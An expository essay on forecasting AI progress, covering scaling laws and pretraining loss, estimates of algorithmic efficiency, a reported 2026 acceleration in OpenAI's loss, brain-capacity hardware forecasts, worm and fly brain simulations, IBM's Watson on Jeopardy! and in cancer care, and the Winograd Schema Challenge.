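For language models, researchers usually hold the loss constant, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 if the model gave it 50 percent and 2.3 if it gave it 10 percent. The loss on a whole text, which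 some researchers call log-perplexity, is the average over all its words or pieces of words.

Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law, usually a power law of the form

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. *A* and *α* are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as *C* grows.

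Suppose *E* is 1.9, the reducible loss is now 1.0 and *α* is 0.15. Multiplying training compute by 100 then multiplies the reducible loss by 100^(−0.15), or about one half.

| Training compute | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.900 | |
| 100 | 2.400 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 2.150 | 0.250 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.025 | 0.125 |

Each step takes a hundred times as much computation as the one before and lowers the loss by half as much. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for the largest language models, each step takes nearly three years. A scaling law therefore predicts that steady growth in computation will lower the loss by less and less every year. It does not predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do, and a small reduction in loss may matter a great deal in practice.

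### Estimates for language models

A better algorithm reaches the same loss with less training compute, *C*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used data on hundreds of past language models to estimate this saving. They fitted a scaling law that included the date as well as model size and the amount of training text, and counted any improvement that size and text did not explain as algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

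Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress with scores on tests of ability instead of loss. Most tests are useful for only a few years before models do too well on them, so the researchers put all the tests and models on a single scale by using models that had taken several tests. They estimate that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, much faster than most other estimates.

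| What researchers held fixed | Time for the required compute to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 15 months | 1.7 times |
| Accuracy on ImageNet, later estimate | 9 months (range 4 to 25) | 2.5 times (1.4 to 8) |
| Loss of language models | 8.4 months (range 4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Position on the combined scale of abilities | 4.6 months | 6 times |

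*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports the estimate in the last row, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects those in the two rows above it. The ranges are very wide. Five years of progress at the rates estimated for language models would cut the necessary computation by a factor of between 18 and 10,000. Tadepalli notes that estimates from different sources differ by an order of magnitude.

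One reason for the disagreement is that the newest models used both the best algorithms and the most computation, so a statistical fit can easily credit one with the effect of the other. Correcting for this might reduce the factor of 22,000 to about a tenth of its size, according to work by Whitfill discussed in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

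### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the older type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate results. They estimated from other research that innovations they did not test added less than a factor of 10. At small scale, they could therefore account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

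They found a likely explanation when they trained models of different sizes. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, networks that process a text one word at a time. Nearly all later ones are transformers, which process all the words of a passage together. To reach a modest loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer. To reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much, and at the computing budgets of 2017 the gap would have been about 77-fold. The transformer has a larger *α* in the scaling law, so its advantage grows as computation increases.

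At the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Switching to an early form of transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text contributed another 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The evidence for the gain at large scale is indirect, because none of the test models had more than 29 million weights, while GPT-3 already had 175 billion. The calculation also leaves a factor of more than six unexplained.

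If it is roughly right, much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions came from one invention, the transformer, becoming more valuable as training budgets grew. Even if nobody had found anything new after 2017, measured algorithmic progress would have continued every year with an LSTM as the baseline, but would have been zero with a transformer as the baseline. So if spending on training levels off, part of the measured algorithmic progress will stop as well.

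This bias is modest when a comparison covers a short period, and it accumulates mainly in comparisons that span many years and a huge growth in computation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and another a year later with 3×10^25 FLOP. Its older methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the newer methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had tested both sets of methods at the first year's scale, the gain might have been 2.5 times.

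Some of the gain comes from better training text rather than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of published training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each model. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained separate programs to pick out the most useful pages.

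Patel and Han doubt that the same split holds for the largest models. Small models can learn only a limited amount, so they benefit most from careful selection of training data. Improved methods may have helped large models more by preventing training from breaking down on thousands of chips. Measuring the computation saved at small scale does not capture that benefit.

### Effective compute

Forecasters combine computation and algorithms in a single quantity called effective compute, which is a model's training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference date. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before and its methods are three times as efficient, effective compute grows thirtyfold.

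Genewein and colleagues extend the idea to all the hardware available for AI. They assume that computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold in a decade. Without the algorithmic gains, it would grow about 550,000-fold.

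The algorithmic factor is also the least certain of the three. If it were 1.8 a year instead of 3, growth over five years would be about 14,000-fold, and if it were 6.3, more than 7-million-fold. The results of Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that a figure for effective compute means little without a reference method and a scale, because the same improvement produces different gains at different scales.

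### The fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, figures that developers rarely disclose. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and that loss is therefore the best single measure of progress. His figures are for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model only learns to predict. OpenAI measured them on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

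overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of code about 37 percent, GPT-4 about 40 percent, and a model with a loss of 0.8 about 45 percent.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This timing was more surprising than the total improvement, because a scaling law with steady growth in effective compute predicts a gradual slowdown.

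The scaling law can explain such a bend only if effective compute began to grow much faster. The yearly fall in loss is roughly proportional to the number of doublings in effective compute that year, so a fall seven times as steep needs at least seven times as many doublings. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing fourfold a year before the bend, it would have had to grow about 19,000-fold a year afterwards, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, growth of about 18-fold a year would be enough. The slow period before 2026 is therefore probably as unusual as the fast one after it.

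gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation of this kind. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and then used computing power that had been waiting for them. gw presents this as the explanation to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true. Faster research with the help of AI could also have contributed.

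Pachocki's chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from better algorithms. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would separate better methods from bigger runs. Some of the bend in the curve could also come from how the loss was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces, which alters the average loss per piece. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. The blogger doubts it, though OpenAI acknowledges the test sample is small.

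*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes a curve showing that loss also falls over time at a second developer, Anthropic. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write programs.

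That stage matters a great deal. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from further training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that models anyone can download still improved when pretraining loss was held fixed, about half as fast as the best such models overall (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent).

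Pachocki associates groundbreaking results in mathematics with a model whose loss is about 0.76, and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the rate since February 2026, or in almost three years at the earlier rate. The faster rate is estimated from less than a year of data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

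Forecasts that count only hardware have been too low, by a factor of 43,000 for PCAST's planning problem and 44 for image recognition. Adding an average rate of algorithmic progress removes much of that bias but does little to show when advances will come, because the gains arrive unevenly. At the end of 2025, a forecaster with access to OpenAI's pretraining losses could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had stalled, but its fastest recorded improvement came only a few months later.

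## Computers with the estimated capacity of a brain, and attempts to simulate one

An older way to predict when human-level machines will arrive is to estimate how many operations per second would match the brain's work, extend the trend in computing speed until an affordable machine reaches that number, and expect human-level machines soon afterwards. The best-known forecasts of this kind were made between 1997 and 2007, and most of the dates they gave for the hardware have now passed.

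### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it better than most of the brain, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that did a similar job. His estimate has four steps:

1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points of an image, roughly ten times a second. That makes 10^7 detections a second.
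2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

The last step is the weakest. Moravec put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so scaling by the number of neurons would give a factor of 1,000 and a total of only 10^12. Both ways of scaling also assume that the rest of the brain is as easy to imitate as the retina.

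Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's capacity against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so almost any result would have looked plausible.

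Moravec expected supercomputers to pass 10^14 within about ten years, but thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once the hardware cost about $1,000, which he predicted for the 2020s. He expected machines to take longer to master the hardest human skills, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, perhaps until the middle of the century.

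He expected software to keep up with hardware because he blamed AI's past failures on a lack of computing power. Computers became much more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers moved to ever cheaper machines, so their programs still ran at about 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech.

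### Estimates from 10^13 to 10^17

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, first written in 1997, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated the brain's capacity by counting signals between neurons. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 connections (synapses) each, 100 signals a second across each synapse and 5 bits in each signal. The product is 2.5×10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations a second. He treated this as an upper bound and Moravec's 10^14 as a lower one. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5×10^12 operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

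In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by comparing several of its regions with programs that did similar work. His examples were the retina, the circuits that locate sounds and a piece of the cerebellum. They implied 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second for the whole brain, and he adopted 10^16 to be cautious. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10^19. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 operations a second by around 2020, and the software to follow about a decade later. In Edge's *The Singularity* he acknowledged that the software was the more controversial half of the forecast.

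Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey of AI's history and prospects, *2006* (2007), cited frequent estimates that supercomputers had reached about 1 percent of a brain's raw power. If he meant the fastest, IBM's Blue Gene/L, which reached 2.6×10^14 operations a second in 2005, a brain's capacity would be about 2.6×10^16 operations a second. He expected computers to become 1,000 times faster every decade, so that many would have substantially more raw power than a brain by around 2020 and the supercomputers of 2031 would equal 10,000 brains.

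The most thorough estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He relied mainly on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance, and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He gave less weight to Moravec's approach, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain.

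Physics also suggests an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3×10^-21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for some 7×10^21 erasures a second. If each operation involves at least one erasure, the brain cannot do more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith did not consider this kind of argument conclusive, but he put the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software.

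### The estimates against real machines

In November 2011 the fastest supercomputer was Japan's K computer, which ran at 1.051×10^16 FLOP/s and drew 12.7 megawatts, according to the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking (TOP500, 2011). In November 2026 the fastest was LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s (TOP500, 2026). Nvidia's RTX 5090, the company's top gaming card at the start of 2026, does about 10^14 FLOP/s.

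The table shows each machine's speed divided by each estimate. It counts an instruction as one operation, which is a small inaccuracy compared with the spread of the estimates.

| Estimate of one brain, in operations a second | K computer, 2011 | LineShine, 2026 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10^14 | 105 brains | 22,000 brains | 1 brain |
| Carlsmith, probably enough: 10^15 | 10 | 2,200 | 0.1 |
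| Kurzweil: 10^16 | 1 | 220 | 0.01 |
| Schmidhuber, implied: 2.6×10^16 | 0.4 | 85 | 0.004 |
| Bostrom, upper bound: 10^17 | 0.1 | 22 | 0.001 |

The forecasts for supercomputers were fairly accurate. Blue Gene/L passed Bostrom's lower bound in 2005, and Japan's Fugaku, at about 4×10^17 operations per second, had passed his upper bound by 2020. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach 10^16 early in the 2010s, and the K computer did so in 2011.

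Moravec's forecast for cheap hardware was also right, at least for speed. The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Programs can use its speed only if they can split their work into thousands of parallel pieces, as neural networks can.

Moravec estimated that the brain stores about one byte in each of 100 trillion synapses, or 10^14 bytes, and he expected a computer's memory to grow in step with its speed. But the card has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 3,000 times too little. Carlsmith warns that the amount of memory and the rate at which data moves in and out of it often limit a brain model more than arithmetic does. He mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

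Kurzweil was too optimistic about cheap hardware. The RTX 5090 came out five years after the date he predicted, at about the right price, but was about a hundred times slower than the 10^16 calculations per second he expected. Even Nvidia's advertised speed for calculations with very low-precision numbers, about 3.4×10^15 per second, is only a third of his figure.

Schmidhuber's prediction of 10,000 brains by 2031 also looks out of reach. LineShine equals about 85 brains by his implied estimate of a brain's capacity, so the speed record would have to rise nearly 120-fold in five years. It rose about 210-fold in the fifteen years from the K computer to LineShine.

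That slower growth also weakens an argument that Kurzweil used to defend the method. He said that if his estimate of the brain's capacity was too low by a factor of 1,000, exponential growth would make up the difference in about eight years. But the supercomputer record has doubled only about every two years since 2011, and at that pace a factor of 1,000 would take nearly twenty years.

### Why capable software did not arrive with the hardware

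By Moravec's estimate, the K computer had the capacity of a hundred brains in 2011. A year later, Karpathy judged that machines were nowhere near understanding a funny photograph. Nobody had a program that could have made the K computer understand one, despite its speed.

Part of the reason is that the method counts only the computation needed to run a finished system, and developing one takes far more. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

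His estimates can also give a rough figure for the computation a person uses in learning. A brain that does 10^15 operations a second does about 10^24 in thirty years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about a third as many operations, GPT-4 about 20 times as many and GPT-6 Astra about 1,000 times as many. A forecaster who expected human-level machines once training compute matched a human upbringing would have expected them between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The comparison leaves out two advantages people have. They learn from far fewer examples than language models do, and evolution shaped their brains before they were born.

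Bostrom's "wild guess" about the software was that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. They did not, and they still disagree about how the brain learns. He also wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. The leading AI systems of 2026 are vastly larger networks trained with backpropagation. Bostrom was right about the hardware and that a few general learning rules could produce much of a system's ability, but he expected those rules to come from the study of the brain.

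### A worm with 302 neurons

Simulating a nervous system tests the role of computing power more directly. If computing power were the main obstacle, researchers should have been able to simulate the smallest nervous systems long ago. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists can identify each by name. Biologists published the first map of its wiring in 1986.

Simulating the worm takes very little computation. Blue Brain, a Swiss project that began in 2005, set out to simulate a small column of brain tissue in great detail. According to a postscript Bostrom added that year, it planned to use 2.28×10^13 operations a second for 10,000 neurons, or about 2.3 billion for each neuron. At the same level of detail, the worm's 302 neurons would need about 7×10^11 operations a second, less than half of what the $500 GTX 580 gaming card could do in 2010. At Moravec's 1,000 instructions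 per neuron, a computer from 1960 would have been fast enough.

On 1 January 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili announced on Twitter his New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. The magazine Asterisk reports that researchers were then making progress on simulating the worm's movement, but not its brain. Stephen Larson, a graduate student in neuroscience, saw the message, and in early 2011 the two helped found OpenWorm, an open-source project run largely by volunteers.

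By 2014 OpenWorm had a prototype that could crawl. Simulated neurons drove simulated muscles, the muscles moved a body, and the body's movement fed back to the neurons. But OpenWorm now says that all 302 neurons were identical, that programmers had set their properties by hand, and that nobody had checked the model against experimental data. The prototype therefore showed that programmers could produce worm-like movement, but not that real worms produce it in the same way.

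OpenWorm's February 2026 roadmap sets out a path from the present simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulation of all 959 cells in its body, but most of the detailed designs are still drafts. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* lists attempts to simulate the worm since about 1997 and concludes that all of them have failed.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A simple model of a neuron shows what the researchers lacked. Neuron *i* has a voltage *V*ᵢ, which changes according to

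*C* × d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = −*g* × (*V*ᵢ − *E*) + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ × *s*(*V*ⱼ)

The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards its resting level, *E*, at a speed that depends on the cell's electrical properties, *g* and *C*. The second term adds up the signals from all the other neurons. Each signal depends on the sending neuron's voltage through the function *s*. The strength of the connection is *w*ᵢⱼ, which is positive if the connection excites the receiving neuron and negative if it inhibits it.

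A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect, and therefore which values of *w* are not zero. The number of synapses between two neurons roughly indicates the strength of their connection. But the map does not show the cells' electrical properties or the function *s*, and it often does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits. Real neurons are also more complicated than this equation. They contain many kinds of ion channel, the pores that let electric charge through the cell membrane, and they respond to chemicals that spread through the tissue without following the wiring.

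A faster computer solves the equation more quickly and can try millions of values for the unknown quantities. But many different sets of values make a simulated worm wriggle convincingly, and most would probably fail in a new situation, such as a touch on the nose or the loss of a neuron. Researchers can rule out the wrong sets only by recording what living neurons do under many different conditions.

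Such recordings are slow and difficult to make. OpenWorm highlights the work of Nicoletti and colleagues, who built realistic electrical models of two kinds of worm neuron in 2019, 33 years after the wiring map. Biologists have since recorded and stimulated single cells throughout the worm's nervous system, but according to an article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, these data sets are still too small to model the whole worm. The article proposes a concerted effort to collect the missing data and then apply the methods to fish, mice and eventually people.

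### The Human Brain Project

Much better-funded researchers met the same problem in larger brains. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project, said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. They had to infer most of the connections between the neurons from general rules, because experimenters had measured only a small fraction.

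The European Union had meanwhile chosen Markram's much larger Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes. It ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and cost about €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. Many thought it was too early to attempt a simulation, because so little was known about how the brain's circuits work. After mediation, the project changed its leadership and concentrated on brain atlases, shared data and software for other researchers. These have been useful, but the project ended without a simulation of a human brain.

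A 2013 experiment on the K computer illustrates how little researchers could do with computing power alone. To test software and hardware, a Japanese and German team simulated 1.73 billion neurons, about 2 percent of the number in a human brain, with 10.4 trillion synapses. One second of activity took 40 minutes to compute. The team connected the neurons at random because nobody had a map to copy, so the network could not be expected to do anything that a real piece of brain does.

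### The fruit fly

Simulations of the fruit fly have gone better because the measurements are better. In October 2024 the international consortium FlyWire published a wiring map of an adult fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Artificial neural networks traced the neurons through millions of electron-microscope images, and people corrected the mistakes.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model that year. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties. Software had predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and they used these predictions to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and help extend the fly's mouthparts. The model is simple enough to run on a laptop.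 It simulates the brain but not the body, does not learn, and leaves out internal states such as hunger.

Another 2024 study used computation to fill in missing measurements. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and set the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses by training it to detect motion. The trained network's activity agreed with recordings from 26 earlier experiments. More computation can therefore partly replace measurements if researchers have a good wiring map and know what the circuit is for, but they lack both for most of the human brain.

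### Brain capacity as a rough guide

Defenders of the brain-capacity method reply that these failures are irrelevant to it, because a machine could match a brain's abilities without copying its neurons, just as a plane can fly without feathers. They say that matching the brain's capacity was only meant as a necessary condition for human-level machines, or as a rough guide to when they might become possible.

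This is a fair account of the views of Carlsmith, who wrote that his figures do not imply machines as capable as the brain "anytime soon", and of Bostrom, who in 2008 put the chance of machines far surpassing human ability by 2033 below 50 percent. It describes the others' views less well. Carlsmith quotes Moravec as calling computer power "the pacing factor for AI", Kurzweil allowed only a decade for the software, and Schmidhuber was convinced that theory and software would keep up with the hardware.

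The estimates also do not show how much computation is necessary. Carlsmith asked how much would be enough, and a more efficient method than the brain's might need less. GPT-3 performs about 3.5×10^11 operations for each piece of text it writes. At ten pieces a second, faster than most people talk, that is 3.5×10^12 operations a second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. GPT-3 was far from human-level intelligence, but it wrote fluent prose, which few people in 1998 would have expected from so little computation.

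The method has a better record as a rough guide. AI began to improve quickly as affordable hardware approached the lower estimates. Moravec also predicted that supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer would process large sets of training examples, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper machines. Developers now train and distribute AI models in much this way.

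However, the guide is too imprecise to support a forecast for a given date. Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 10^13 to 10^17, a factor of 10,000. If the computation a dollar buys grows by 49 percent a year, as it has for AI chips since 2023, affordable hardware will take about 23 years to cross that range. Developing the software will take more time.

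## Understanding pictures and language

Researchers in 2011 and 2012 described the software they thought a machine would need to understand language and pictures. IBM's engineers explained how they built Watson, the computer that won a television quiz in February 2011. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, had just proposed a test that he thought a machine could pass only with common sense. In October 2012 Andrej Karpathy listed the knowledge needed to find a photograph funny.

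### Watson on *Jeopardy!*

The clues on *Jeopardy!* cover almost any subject and often contain puns. Three contestants compete to ring in first, and a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports on nearly 2,000 past games, in which winners typically answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues and got 85 to 95 percent of those right. IBM's existing question-answering program, one of the best of the time, had taken four people six years to develop, and it got 13 percent of a sample of *Jeopardy!* clues right.

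Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, reports that most people at IBM thought it was impossible. In a feasibility study at the end of 2006, his team estimated that success would take three to five years, and it took about four.

Looking answers up in a database worked for fewer than 2 percent of the clues, partly because a sample of 20,000 clues asked for 2,500 different kinds of thing. Watson mostly searched ordinary text instead:

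1. It analysed the clue's grammar and picked out the word for the kind of answer required, such as "country".
2. It searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. For about 85 percent of clues, the right answer was among the top 250.
3. Quick checks cut the list to about 100.
4. It searched again for passages that mentioned each candidate together with the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence.
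5. It merged different names for the same thing and combined the scores into a single confidence for each answer. A learning program had set the weight of each score by practising on old clues with known answers.
6. It rang in if its confidence in the best answer was high enough.

One clue read, "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." The search found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974", which made both men candidates. A scorer that counted shared words rated them almost equally. Another, which compared the grammar of the clue and the sentence, rated Nixon higher because he received the pardon.

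An early version of Watson took two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. The engineers spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds. The final machine had 2,880 cores in 90 servers. IBM (2011) put its speed at around 80 trillion operations a second. That is slightly slower than one RTX 5090 gaming card, though Watson had 500 times as much memory.

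Watson finished with $77,147, Ken Jennings with $24,000 and Brad Rutter with $21,600, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*. Watson's best-known mistake was answering "Toronto" in the category US Cities. IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound.

Ferrucci had assumed from the start that there would be "no silver bullet, no single algorithm" for answering questions. Watson combined more than 100 techniques, which different researchers could develop separately. In 2011 it was reasonable to expect that machines would come to handle language this way, and the approach had just produced the field's most famous success.

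### Watson in hospitals

IBM next turned Watson into a medical adviser called Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. By 2017, after three years on sale, it had been adopted by only a few dozen hospitals, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT. Its recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, although IBM had advertised a machine that drew insights from millions of pages of research. The doctors told the system which treatment to prefer for which kind of patient, and covering seven types of cancer this way took nearly six years.

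A Danish hospital found that Watson agreed with the hospital's doctors in only about 33 percent of cases and decided not to buy it. Agreement elsewhere was as high as 96 percent for some cancers. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that Watson could improve on the doctors' decisions.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent more than three years and $60 million on its own Watson project before shelving it. Lynda Chin, who led the project, said the abbreviations, errors and shorthand in medical records made them far harder for a machine to read than anyone had expected. She also said even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to reveal useful patterns. Morris (2018) describes internal documents that mentioned "unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which the report attributed to training with hypothetical patients. No patient came to harm, and IBM disputed the account.

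The quiz had suited Watson's method unusually well. Each clue had one accepted answer, which usually appeared in some text, and the engineers had thousands of old clues for practice. Cancer specialists, by contrast, often disagree about the best treatment, and for many patients there is little evidence to settle the matter. BigDATAwire (2021) reports that Mark Kris, who led Watson's training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, also pointed out that a doctor may take something other than the main point from a research article.

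In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health business to an investment firm. The business had reportedly been losing money on revenue of about $1 billion a year (SiliconANGLE, *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners*, 2022). Anyone who took Watson's *Jeopardy!* win as a sign that machines would soon give expert medical advice was wrong by at least a decade. The systems that later came close owed little to Watson's design.

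### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque wanted a test that a machine could not pass by searching text. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, gives a simpler one: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Any adult asked what is too big answers the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase.

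The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader can't answer the question from grammar alone and has to know that an object fits only into something larger than itself. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A simple rule such as "pick the nearer noun" gives the right answer for one version and the wrong answer for the other, so on average it scores 50 percent, the same as guessing.

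Levesque and his colleagues called the test "Google-proof", meaning that statistics from a large collection of text would not help much. They considered it far beyond the technology of the time. They thought the most likely way to pass was to write down common-sense knowledge about space, time, emotions and much else in a formal language, and to give the machine procedures for reasoning with it. They claimed that a machine that passed would very probably be doing something we would call thinking if a person did it.

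They had rejected a test of intelligence based on reading the distorted numbers that websites use to keep out automated programs. They argued that a program trained on an enormous database of such numbers might read them perfectly without thinking in any full sense. They did not expect the same objection to apply to their sentences.

For several years the results supported them. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the only contest, held in 2016 with similar pronoun questions taken mostly from books. Six programs entered, and the best scored 58 percent. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance result on Levesque's own collection was 57.1 percent, in 2018. Language models reached 72.5 percent in May 2019 and 90.1 percent that November, compared with about 95 percent for people.

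A language model can attempt the test without any rules about trophies or suitcases. A program writes the sentence twice, once ending "because the trophy is too big" and once ending "because the suitcase is too big". The model calculates a probability for each version, and the program chooses the more probable one. The model that scored 90.1 percent also had extra training on tens of thousands of similar questions, which researchers had paid people on the internet to write.

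### Why passing the test proved less than expected

Two of the test's three designers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped write the 2022 account of its defeat, which concluded that the test had not measured common sense. In 37 of the 273 questions in the standard set, ordinary word associations reveal the answer. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. "Repaired" is associated with roofs more than with trees, so a program can choose correctly without working out what happened. Other researchers found that scores fell considerably when they corrected for such clues, for lenient scoring and for answers that had leaked into the training text.

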